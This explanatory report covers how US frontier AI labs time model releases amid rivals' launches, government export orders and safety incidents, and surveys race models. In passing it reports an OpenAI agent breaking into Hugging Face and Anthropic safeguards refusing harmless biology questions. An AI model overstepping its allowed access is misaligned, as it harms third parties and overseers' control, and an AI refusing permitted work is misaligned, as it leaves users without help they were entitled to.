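# Competition among US frontier AI labs and how one lab's safety incident or government order affects its rivals' releases

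## The three companies, how they release models, and who in Washington can intervene

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The main ones in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. During 2026 they released their strongest models within weeks of one another, each overtaking the last, a pattern known as leapfrogging. They sell to many of the same customers and deal with the same officials, so trouble at one can affect the others. An accident with one company's model, or a government order to withdraw it, may lead a rival to rush a launch, delay it or restrict access. This is called a spillover. It is easy to confuse with the effect of a common cause, which acts on several companies at once, such as a new level of hacking ability that their models reach at about the same time.

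Most of the evidence comes from two episodes in 2026. The first began in June, when a US Commerce Department order took two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline. Two weeks later, OpenAI launched its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of approved customers. The second was a run of safety incidents at OpenAI between July and September. A safety incident is a failure of a model or its safeguards that causes harm or could have caused it.

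### What the companies sell and who pays for it

OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex. It also sells other firms access to its models through an API, which lets their software send requests to the models and get answers back. Anthropic sells its Claude models in much the same ways but relies more on business customers. According to Fortune (2026), its pitch to investors was that it leads the enterprise market. Google builds its Gemini models in its Google DeepMind division and puts them into its search engine, office software and cloud services.

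Google can fund all this from an established and very profitable business, while the other two depend on outside money. OpenAI's large investors include Microsoft and SoftBank. Fortune (2026) listed Amazon, Microsoft, the chipmaker Nvidia and Google among Anthropic's backers, so Google owns part of a competitor. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, counted Amazon and Google as both Anthropic's largest shareholders and its largest revenue counterparties. When a Claude model goes offline, Gemini has one less competitor but Google's stake in Anthropic could lose value, so Google's interest in Anthropic's troubles is less clear than OpenAI's.

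Anthropic (2026) filed publicly for a stock market listing on October 26, and the filing shows why a release date is worth so much. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Usage-based sales brought in 80 percent of that revenue, or roughly $72 million a day. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who have made no long-term commitment, but its costs are far less flexible. A single equipment lease commits it to about $125.2 billion in rent over five years, or some $25 billion a year, and some of its infrastructure contracts require payment even for capacity it does not use. Anthropic would therefore lose money quickly if customers moved to a rival's better model. A delayed launch would not cost it the whole $72 million a day, though, because its older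 models would still sell.

By the end of September, more than 1,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $1 million over twelve months, including about 250 that had each brought at least $10 million. Buyers of that size have reason to want the strongest model available and to want it to stay available. Franzen advised them to weigh continuity of service and the ability to switch suppliers alongside performance.

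Investors add to the pressure to release new models. Fortune (2026) wrote in June that OpenAI and Anthropic had spent much of the past year outdoing each other with releases to win business customers and justify their valuations. Anthropic had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, which put it ahead of OpenAI for the first time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and both needed to, because even massive revenue was not keeping pace with spending, according to Primack (2026) in *Anthropic files for its IPO*. Anthropic listed on November 19. It raised a record $81.3 billion and was briefly worth more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A strong new model helps a company that is about to sell shares,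 but a government order to switch one off hurts it, and Fortune raised that worry about Anthropic's valuation four days after the June order.

### From the training run to general release

In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, a company runs enormous quantities of text and other data through thousands of chips for weeks or months until the model can predict what comes next. In later training, the company teaches it to follow instructions, carry out long tasks and refuse dangerous requests. During both stages, in practice only the company decides whether to stop. It can cancel a run, pause it or wait for better safeguards.

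Staff usually start working with a model well before customers do, so an accident can happen before anyone outside the company has been offered the model. An OpenAI agent (a model that acts by itself over many steps) drew attention to this risk when it broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Axios' September *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House's plan for overseeing advanced models had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents before release.

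Safety testing overlaps with internal use. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes one model's testing in unusual detail. The company spent several weeks attacking its own safeguards, using more than 700,000 hours of GPU time for automated attacks, and hired outside experts to attack them by hand. It trained the model to refuse prohibited help with hacking. It also added separate programs that monitor the output as the model produces it. When one of these flags a possible violation in a high-risk case, it can pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation. Government specialists may also test the model at this stage, and "pre-deployment testing" usually refers to this government testing. Bad results from company or government tests give the company grounds to delay or shelve the release.

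The next stage is a limited preview, a first release to a small group of chosen customers. The GPT-5.6 preview began on June 26. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) puts the number of customers at roughly 20. OpenAI used the preview to test whether its safeguards got in the way of legitimate work. It kept the group this small because the government had asked it to, and in its announcement of the preview it objected to making this the normal way to release models.

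General availability, when any paying customer or the public can use the model, followed in July. Most of the revenue starts at this point, but risks remain. A company can still withdraw a model or tighten its safeguards, and the June order showed that the government can force a model off the market days after launch. The timing of such an order can also cost a company money. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) noted that labs typically subsidize their most powerful models at first, and that Anthropic had planned to include its new ones in paid subscriptions for only two weeks before charging extra for use. The order cut that introductory period short.

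### Safety frameworks, capability thresholds and jailbreaks

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which safeguards each capability requires before training or release. The lab writes, applies and can revise the framework. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework.

A capability threshold is the point in such a policy at which a model can do a specified dangerous thing and stricter rules apply. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the GPT-5.6 models, was below its "Critical" threshold for hacking because, in tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, the model found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not put together a complete working attack by itself. A model that crosses a threshold can still be released. OpenAI later released Astra, which Axios described as the first model to reach the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk.

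A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Some jailbreaks work in only one situation, and testers worry most about universal ones, which work in many. The US government cited jailbreaks as its reason for acting against Anthropic in June, according to the German broadcaster DW, and Anthropic replied that the problem was minor and that rival models shared it. If Anthropic was right that rivals shared the problem, the government could have cited the same reason for acting against OpenAI or Google.

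### What officials can order and what they can only ask for

The Commerce Department has the strongest power to intervene. Its Bureau of Industry and Security runs US export controls, which are binding and can require a company to get a license before sending sensitive technology abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national can count as an export even inside the US. In June, Commerce used these controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by taking both models offline. Michael Volkov, a lawyer quoted by the investor site Oninvest, called it the first use of an export control against a commercial AI product.

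Commerce also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models under agreements with the companies. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk, and it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes evaluations before and after release, some in classified settings, often on versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. The agreements let CAISI examine a model and advise the company, but they are not a license to release it.

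The White House bodies have less formal power than their prominence suggests. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" based on their hacking ability. The NSA must consult officials including the National Cyber Director, who coordinates federal cybersecurity policy, and the president's science adviser, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Both also helped prepare a voluntary framework for government access to new models. The order gave neither official authority to forbid a release, though they can call companies in. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter reported in June that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross,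 was holding his own technical meetings while at odds with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent over the administration's response to AI.

Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model counts as covered and can give the government access for up to 30 days. The order places this period before the model's release to "other trusted partners", although news reports generally describe it as 30 days before public release. A limited preview could therefore follow the review and delay general availability further. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) attributed the short window and voluntary design to David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, while others wanted the framework to be mandatory.

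The White House finished the framework by early August but did not publish it, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported. People briefed on White House meetings told Axios for its August *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either term. They said it excludes open models, which anyone can download, and described limits on employees' access to a model during the review.

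None of this removed the Commerce Department's power. Trump's order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license for releasing AI models, but another clause preserves whatever authority agencies already have by law. Commerce could therefore act against Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order. The two clauses also explain a dispute over GPT-5.6. When a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for general release, a White House official replied, in the updated version of Axios' July *Scoop*, that no such permission was required or granted. That reply is legally defensible, but it leaves out that OpenAI had just watched the same administration shut down a rival's models. Even in May, before the order, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that people at top AI companies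 said they were cooperating to avoid "more draconian steps".

Other agencies can hurt a company without directly changing its release dates. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a national security risk, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sent Anthropic a demand for information in October.

### Accidents, orders and warnings

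An accident, a government order and a company's warning about its own model can each affect a rival's plans in different ways. An accident is evidence about technology that rivals may share, so a competitor that trains similar agents has reason to check its own. How much it can learn depends on what the first company discloses. An order takes a competing product off the market. It also shows which power officials are ready to use and on what grounds, which is useful to any company planning a launch in the same month.

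One lab's warning about its own model can affect a rival's release even without a safety failure or a government order. In the spring Anthropic told officials that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws that criminals could exploit. Sacks later complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had "spiked the cortisol level" in Washington, but he granted that there was some truth in the warning. The warning gave officials reason to worry about any model with that ability. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview, an earlier version, on one test of exploiting flaws while producing about a third as much output. Officials might therefore have asked OpenAI for a restricted launch even if they had never acted against Anthropic.

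### Main dates, from April 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic warns Washington about the hacking ability of its Mythos model | O'Brien |
| May 5 | CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | NIST |
| June 1 | Anthropic files confidentially for a stock market listing | Fortune |
| June 2 | Trump signs the order on voluntary government access to frontier models | Federal Register |
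| June 12 | Commerce imposes export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | DW |
| June 26 | OpenAI begins its limited preview of GPT-5.6; Commerce lets Mythos 5 return for a small group | O'Brien |
| July | OpenAI makes GPT-5.6 generally available after CAISI tests it | Axios |
| August 3–4 | The White House completes its framework and reviews it with companies, unpublished | Axios |
| By September 9 | An OpenAI agent has broken into Hugging Face, and OpenAI has released Astra | Axios |
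| October 26 | Anthropic files publicly for its listing | Anthropic |
| November 19 | Anthropic's shares begin trading on Nasdaq | CBS News |

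## How rivals' launches set the date of a release

When a lab launches a stronger model, its rivals' customers can compare it with the one they already use almost immediately. On July 9, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly, Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* quoted people who had already used both it and Anthropic's Fable 5. The investor Matt Shumer found Fable better for almost every task he had tried. Dan Shipper, chief executive of the company Every, recommended Fable for the most ambitious work and GPT-5.6 for everyday jobs.

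Customers can act on such comparisons fairly easily, because the same cloud services sell several companies' models, so a customer can change models without changing suppliers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the sellers of that model, even though Google makes a competing one and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, wrote that Microsoft and Amazon want to be "the routers to the right models at the right time".

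People who never compare models themselves learn about a new leader from rankings. Reporters and investors often cite the Intelligence Index, a single score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The current version gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The firm sometimes tests a model before launch. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026), it did so for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and announced on September 1, the day of the launch, that the model had taken first place.

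A company that has fallen behind its rivals then faces questions from its shareholders and staff. On the July earnings call of Alphabet, Google's parent company, an analyst asked chief executive Sundar Pichai how confident he was that Gemini could remain at the frontier, according to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026).

A finished model loses value while it waits for release. Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's top model on September 1. Three weeks later the company released Opus 5.5, which costs less to run and, according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5*, performs at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work. If Anthropic had held Fable 5.1 back for those three weeks, it would have launched an expensive model next to a cheaper one that was nearly as good. A rival's launch can also reduce the value of a waiting model, and the company can't control when that launch happens.

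Managers who see a rival pull ahead can shorten the remaining work on their own model and launch it early, or keep improving it if it would compare badly. They can also cut prices, which requires no model training. Google sold its Gemini 4 Argon model at half price when it launched on September 30, and Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 a fifth below Fable 5.1. Sankrityayan (2026) argued in *July 2026 AI Releases* that labs now compete less to have the most capable model than to offer the right one at the right price for a particular kind of work.

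### The release calendar

The table below lists the three companies' flagship launches from November 2025 to early December 2026. It dates each launch from the first day outside customers had access, even if only a selected group did. It leaves out smaller and specialized models, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview of April 7, which the company never offered to the public.

Most of the 2026 dates come from Evertune, which tracks model releases. They may be off by a day, because Evertune's current list dates GPT-5.4 to March 5 while its *AI Model Release Dashboard* gives March 4. The dates for the two oldest Claude models come from headlessmode's *Claude Opus 4.6*, and the date for Fable 5.2 comes from *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026). The table dates GPT-6.2 Astra to November 17, when Artificial Analysis published its results, so the launch may have been slightly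 earlier.

| First outside access | Company | Model | Days since previous launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 18, 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | – |
| November 24 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 |
| December 11 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 17 |
| February 5, 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 |
| February 19 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |
| March 5 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 14 |
| April 16 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 42 |
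| April 23 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 7 |
| May 28 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 35 |
| June 9 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 12 |
| June 26 (restricted) | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | 17 |
| July 24 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 28 |
| September 1 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 39 |
| September 3 (restricted) | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 2 |
| September 22 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 19 |
| September 30 (restricted) | Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 8 |
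| October 28 (restricted) | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 |
| November 9 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 12 |
| By November 17 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 |
| November 18 | Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 1 |

These twenty launches span exactly a year, so a new flagship arrived every 19 days on average. More than half of the gaps were two weeks or shorter. Anthropic launched nine of the models, about 44 days apart, and OpenAI launched six, about 68 days apart. Google launched five, but 223 days passed between its second and third.

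Several launches fell on the same day or in the same week, especially if smaller models count. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a specialized coding model, on February 5, the same day Anthropic released Opus 4.6. The Business Index's *AI's Biggest Labs Are Racing So Fast Buyers Can't Keep Up* (2026) counted major releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in the first week of September. On September 22, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the cheaper versions of Astra, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 on September 28, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29, and Google released Gemini 4 Argon on September 30.

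These clusters could be due to chance. Twenty dates scattered at random over a year would produce about six gaps of a week or less, and the table has only four, or five if GPT-6.2 Astra came out a day or two before November 17. Some companies may still have timed their launches against a rival's, since a company with a finished model can hold it for a few days or release it sooner when it hears of a rival's plans. The dates alone can't show which launches were timed this way, so the better evidence is what companies did internally after a rival's launch.

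### OpenAI's "code red"

The best documented case of a hurried release is OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which followed Google's launch of Gemini 3 in November 2025. Google promoted Gemini 3 by citing its lead on several industry leaderboards. In early December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly issued an internal "code red". According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI launches GPT‑5.2 AI model after ‘code red’ to counter Google competition*, he responded to Gemini 3 by pausing non-core projects and moving teams to speed up development. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on December 11, 23 days after Google's launch.

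OpenAI could not have built GPT-5.2 in that time. Pretraining alone can take months, so most of the model must have existed before Gemini 3 appeared. The order could only have affected the last steps, such as later training, testing and preparing the product for customers, and it probably moved the launch by days or weeks. Even so, one company's launch affected another's, at the stage when a company does much of its safety testing.

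Anthropic launched Opus 4.5 six days after Gemini 3. S&P Global (2026) wrote that Gemini 3 "kicked off a flurry of model announcements", with Opus 4.5 regaining the lead on some coding tests and GPT-5.2 then making gains in reasoning. But Anthropic's launch may already have been due, since six days leave almost no time to change a model and no Anthropic order comparable to Altman's has become public.

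OpenAI gained a very small lead by rushing GPT-5.2. When Artificial Analysis published version 4.0 of its index in January, GPT-5.2 scored 50, Opus 4.5 scored 49 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 48, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*.

### First place in October and November 2026

First place on the index changed hands twice within two weeks. On October 27, Artificial Analysis introduced version 5, with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 first at 58, GPT-6 Astra second at 57, and Google's Argon at 50. The next day Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon, which took the lead with 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Carbon stayed first for twelve days, until Anthropic launched Fable 5.2, which scored 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

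OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then took second place. Gemini 4 Neon came third with 61 points, one more than Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Carbon had dropped from first to fourth in three weeks.

Most customers could not use Carbon when it took the lead, because Google had opened it only to selected users. Google had done the same with Argon, which first went to vetted cybersecurity defenders and became generally available 13 days later. A limited preview lets a company enter the rankings, gain publicity and put pressure on rivals before it is ready to sell the model widely.

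Anthropic's product page for Fable 5.2 compares the model's results with those of Carbon and GPT-6 Astra. Carbon is ahead on one test, of business workflows, by 53.9 percent to 51.4. Anthropic could have added that comparison in twelve days, but it could hardly have developed the model in that time in response to Carbon. Whether Carbon changed the launch date is unknown.

The one-point margins deserve little weight. On September 30, GPT-6 Astra and Argon were tied at 53 under an earlier version of the index (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Four weeks later, Astra led by seven points under version 5, although neither company had launched a replacement under the same name. Raschka (2026) warns that scores from different versions can reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. Even within version 5, Carbon's score rose from 59 to 60 by November 18, a change as large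 as its winning margin over Opus 5.5.

### Why Google kept Gemini 3.5 Pro back

Competition can also delay a launch. Before Google's developer conference in May, Pichai told reporters that the company was using Gemini 3.5 Pro internally and that the model would "roll out to everyone next month". Google did not release it in June, and in mid-July Bloomberg reported that the company was spending extra time on the model's coding, which had fallen short. According to eWeek's *Google Promised Gemini 3.5 Pro by June, but It’s Still Not Here* (2026), Google refreshed the training data in late June, but the results disappointed the company.

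Alphabet's shares fell nearly 3 percent after the report, according to Outlook Business. Some Google engineers and researchers were frustrated and feared losing ground to OpenAI and Anthropic. Google still waited, despite the usual pressure from investors and staff to launch. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.6 widely, and Anthropic's Fable 5 was back on sale after the June order, so a Google model that was weak at coding would have had to compete with both from its first week.

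Each month of delay also raised the standard Gemini 3.5 Pro had to meet because, as eWeek pointed out, developers would compare it with newer rivals than the ones Google had aimed to beat. Google may never have met that standard. When Argon appeared on September 30, Artificial Analysis called it Google's first proprietary model above the smaller Flash class in more than seven months and named Gemini 3.1 Pro as the previous one. Google had moved on to the next generation while 3.5 Pro was still unreleased.

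The delay probably had other causes besides coding. Bloomberg's sources also blamed the number of teams that have a say in a Google release, since Gemini goes into Search, Maps, YouTube and other products. A Google spokesperson also mentioned talks with the US government about model testing. The share price is weak evidence of what the delay cost, because other news can move a stock on the same day.

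After the delay, Google changed its schedule. Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* reported that Google planned to release models and updates almost monthly to counter the pace of OpenAI and Anthropic. Google kept to this plan in the autumn, releasing Carbon 28 days after Argon and Neon 21 days after Carbon. Smaller, more frequent releases reduce the damage from any single delay because the next model is only weeks away.

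### What haste costs

The clearest evidence of rushed releases comes from 2025. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a model card, the report in which a developer describes a model's safety tests and limitations. It had still not published one by April 9, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). Google had promised such reports at the White House in 2023 and made a similar promise at a summit in Seoul in 2024. OpenAI published its safety report on Deep Research, a research tool, weeks after launch, and critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 too short.

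Google told the two reporters that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that the report was coming. If so, Google didn't skip the tests, but its haste kept outsiders from checking them in time. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, was harsher, saying that companies unable to keep their own reporting promises were "clearly releasing models too quickly".

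Releasing models quickly can also lower their quality. Google's May 2025 update of Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than the March version on some tests, and a June update fixed the problem, according to Artificial Analysis' *Overview of Google I/O benchmarking results* (2025). The firm did not say that Google had hurried, but releasing three versions in about three months left little time to catch such a regression before it reached customers.

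Testing times in 2026 are harder to establish because companies announce when a model launches but seldom when testing began. The shortest figure comes from a weak source, the anonymous site Argus Report, which dates the end of GPT-5.5's pretraining to March 24. That would leave 30 days for later training and safety tests before the launch on April 23.

The estimate for Gemini 4 is better supported. In the week of July 21, Google said it was pretraining its next generation of models, and Argon reached its first users on September 30. If Argon came from that run, Google had about ten weeks at most to finish pretraining, do the later training and test the result. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had put the most likely date for general availability of the flagship Gemini 4 around June 2027, with a 10 percent chance of a date before March 15. Google put Argon on general sale on October 13,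 2026.

Other models had more time before release. One outside user of GPT-5.6 told his followers in July that he had been testing it "for months", partly because the government had asked OpenAI to restrict the launch. OpenAI wrote at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that its staff had used the model for weeks before customers did. The company had also slowed that release to add safety tests after concluding that the model might reach OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

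When OpenAI added those tests, it had fallen behind its rivals' release pace and was trying to recover from the Hugging Face break-in, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI later shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, altogether, which shows that competitive pressure has limits, at least when a company's own tests turn up a serious problem. When tests turn up nothing alarming, it is much harder for outsiders to tell whether the company looked for long enough.

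A company in a hurry can also launch with crude safeguards and refine them later. Anthropic's first safeguards for Fable 5 blocked many harmless questions about biology, and it later announced changes that substantially reduced these false alarms. With Fable 5.1, it promised users of its coding tool far fewer mistaken cybersecurity flags. In these cases, early customers had harmless requests refused, but the public faced no obvious extra danger.

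### How long a lead lasts

A model rarely stays in first place for long. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro led the index in February, four points ahead of Opus 4.6. In MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a copy of the rankings from June 7, GPT-5.4 is less than half a point behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 is three points ahead of it. These scores suggest that OpenAI nearly closed the gap two weeks after Google's launch and overtook Google after nine weeks.

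GPT-5.5 then led for five weeks, until Opus 4.8 beat it by about one point. Opus 4.8 led for twelve days before Fable 5 replaced it; *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* rounds this to "about a week". Carbon also led for twelve days in the autumn.

A company can stay ahead for much longer than any of its models if it keeps replacing them. Anthropic had the top model on June 7, August 6, September 1 and October 27, a run of nearly five months, although the June order took Fable 5 off the market for part of that time. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Opus 5 first on August 6, with a score of 63. Google was out of first place for about six months, from the launch of GPT-5.5 to the launch of Carbon.

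Yet the leaders were usually closer than these stretches suggest. On October 27, GPT-6 Astra was one point behind Opus 5.5, which had come out 19 days after it. By that measure, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was less than one release cycle, and one good launch could reverse it.

Developers of open models trail by more. A speaker in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* put them roughly three to nine months behind the best proprietary models. The gap in points depends heavily on the tests used. It widened from 3 points to 12 when Artificial Analysis moved to version 5, which relies more on private questions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are therefore a more urgent threat to one another than open-model developers are.

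If a company delays a release by six weeks, as Anthropic once chose to do, a model that would have led the index at the start may well be second or third by the end. At the past year's pace, the company should expect its two main rivals to release between one and two new flagships in that time. Of the models whose time in first place is reasonably clear, only Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed there for more than six weeks.

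The loss in sales is harder to estimate and probably smaller than the loss in rank, since older models would keep selling. At its early 2026 pace, Anthropic makes about $3 billion in usage-based sales in six weeks. If a competitor took a tenth of those sales, the delay would cost Anthropic about $300 million.

A six-week wait gives customers with ordinary work little reason to change suppliers, but those with the hardest work have more reason to leave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judged that Fable 5.2 would not be appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommended it for difficult, complex or long tasks. Customers with such tasks are also the most likely to pay for a flagship like Fable 5.2, which costs $26.54 per task to run on the Artificial Analysis tests, compared with $6.44 for Gemini 4 Neon.

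## How one company's accident enters a rival's decision to release

A lab deciding whether to hold back a finished model has to weigh the sales it would lose against the chance that the model causes harm or prompts the government to intervene. A rival's accident can change both, since it may reveal a danger that the lab's own model shares and may send the rival's customers looking for another supplier. Mathematical models of races between developers help explain why a lab might cut corners even when it fears the result, but they are less useful for predicting what it will do in the week after a rival's accident.

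### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes an early model, still cited by researchers, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability c between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so caution slows a team down. After that, only the winner's safety level matters. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

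A team receives 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If another team's AI works, it receives 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. µ determines how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, differences in skill usually decide the race, so a team gains little by dropping its precautions.

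Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to the team than a rival's win, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now slightly more dangerous, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

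Teams choose a lower level of safety, s, when there are more of them or when there is more enmity between them. Having more teams makes each one less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by lowering its safety, while more enmity makes each team care more about stopping the others.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up has to lower its own safety to just under s − Δ. It would then receive about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. The runner-up therefore does better by overtaking whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader lowers its safety to Δ/e to discourage the attempt. At e = 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 percent. Teams that can't see how close their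 rivals are don't react this way.

The formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ = 1.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 teams, e = 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but there are exceptions when each team knows only its own capability. The weak teams then take the risks, and they are less likely to win in a larger field, so extra teams make the outcome safer if µ is high enough. Ignorance is always safest, but at lower enmity full information can be safer than private information, as in the last row.

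The frontier labs know a good deal about one another, and public rankings often put the leaders within a point or two of each other. In this model, those conditions are dangerous. But unlike the model's teams, the labs race again every few weeks. A lab that loses one round can still win the next, so a single loss matters less than it does in the model.

### Newer race models and what they leave out

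Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs moving from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. In the model, this takes 18 months if the labs race and 69 months if they follow a common rule on how much computing power each puts into research on stronger models.

Part of the difference arises from what Gan calls the hazard externality: a lab that speeds up puts every lab at risk but counts only its own share of the expected loss. The contest for commercial leadership explains more of the difference. At racing speed, a month's delay would lower the cumulative hazard, a measure of total danger over the whole period, by 0.083. Without the contest, the labs would accept that delay for a reduction of only 0.0075. If a single lab slows down to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow down only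 part of the way.

These numbers are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. The contest's strength therefore reflects whatever part of that speed impatience and shared danger could not explain.

Firms in a race sometimes slow down voluntarily. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change their speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen at any time, but only while the more advanced firm is above the level that safety research has reached. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

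The firms' behavior depends on the effective hazard, a single number for the danger they would face if both raced. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), they can't sustain a safe pace, because either would gain by racing. If it is above (1 − g)α, a safe pace is an equilibrium and constant racing isn't. Between the two values, either outcome is possible. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

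In the middle range, both firms can end up racing even though both prefer a safe pace. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the hazard is 0.9 and the leader expects its rival to race whatever happens. For each unit of its initial profit, the leader earns 0.3448 if it keeps racing and 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up. That small difference is enough to keep it from slowing down first.

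This suggests that an accident could slow a whole industry if it convinced both firms that the hazard was 1.1 and not 0.4, because racing would then stop being an equilibrium. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, firms know the hazard from the start, so they would learn nothing about it from an accident. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a gloomier model, in which firms race regardless of how large the shared catastrophe would be. The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model has more reason to stop, because only the most advanced firm creates the risk and it can limit that risk by pausing.

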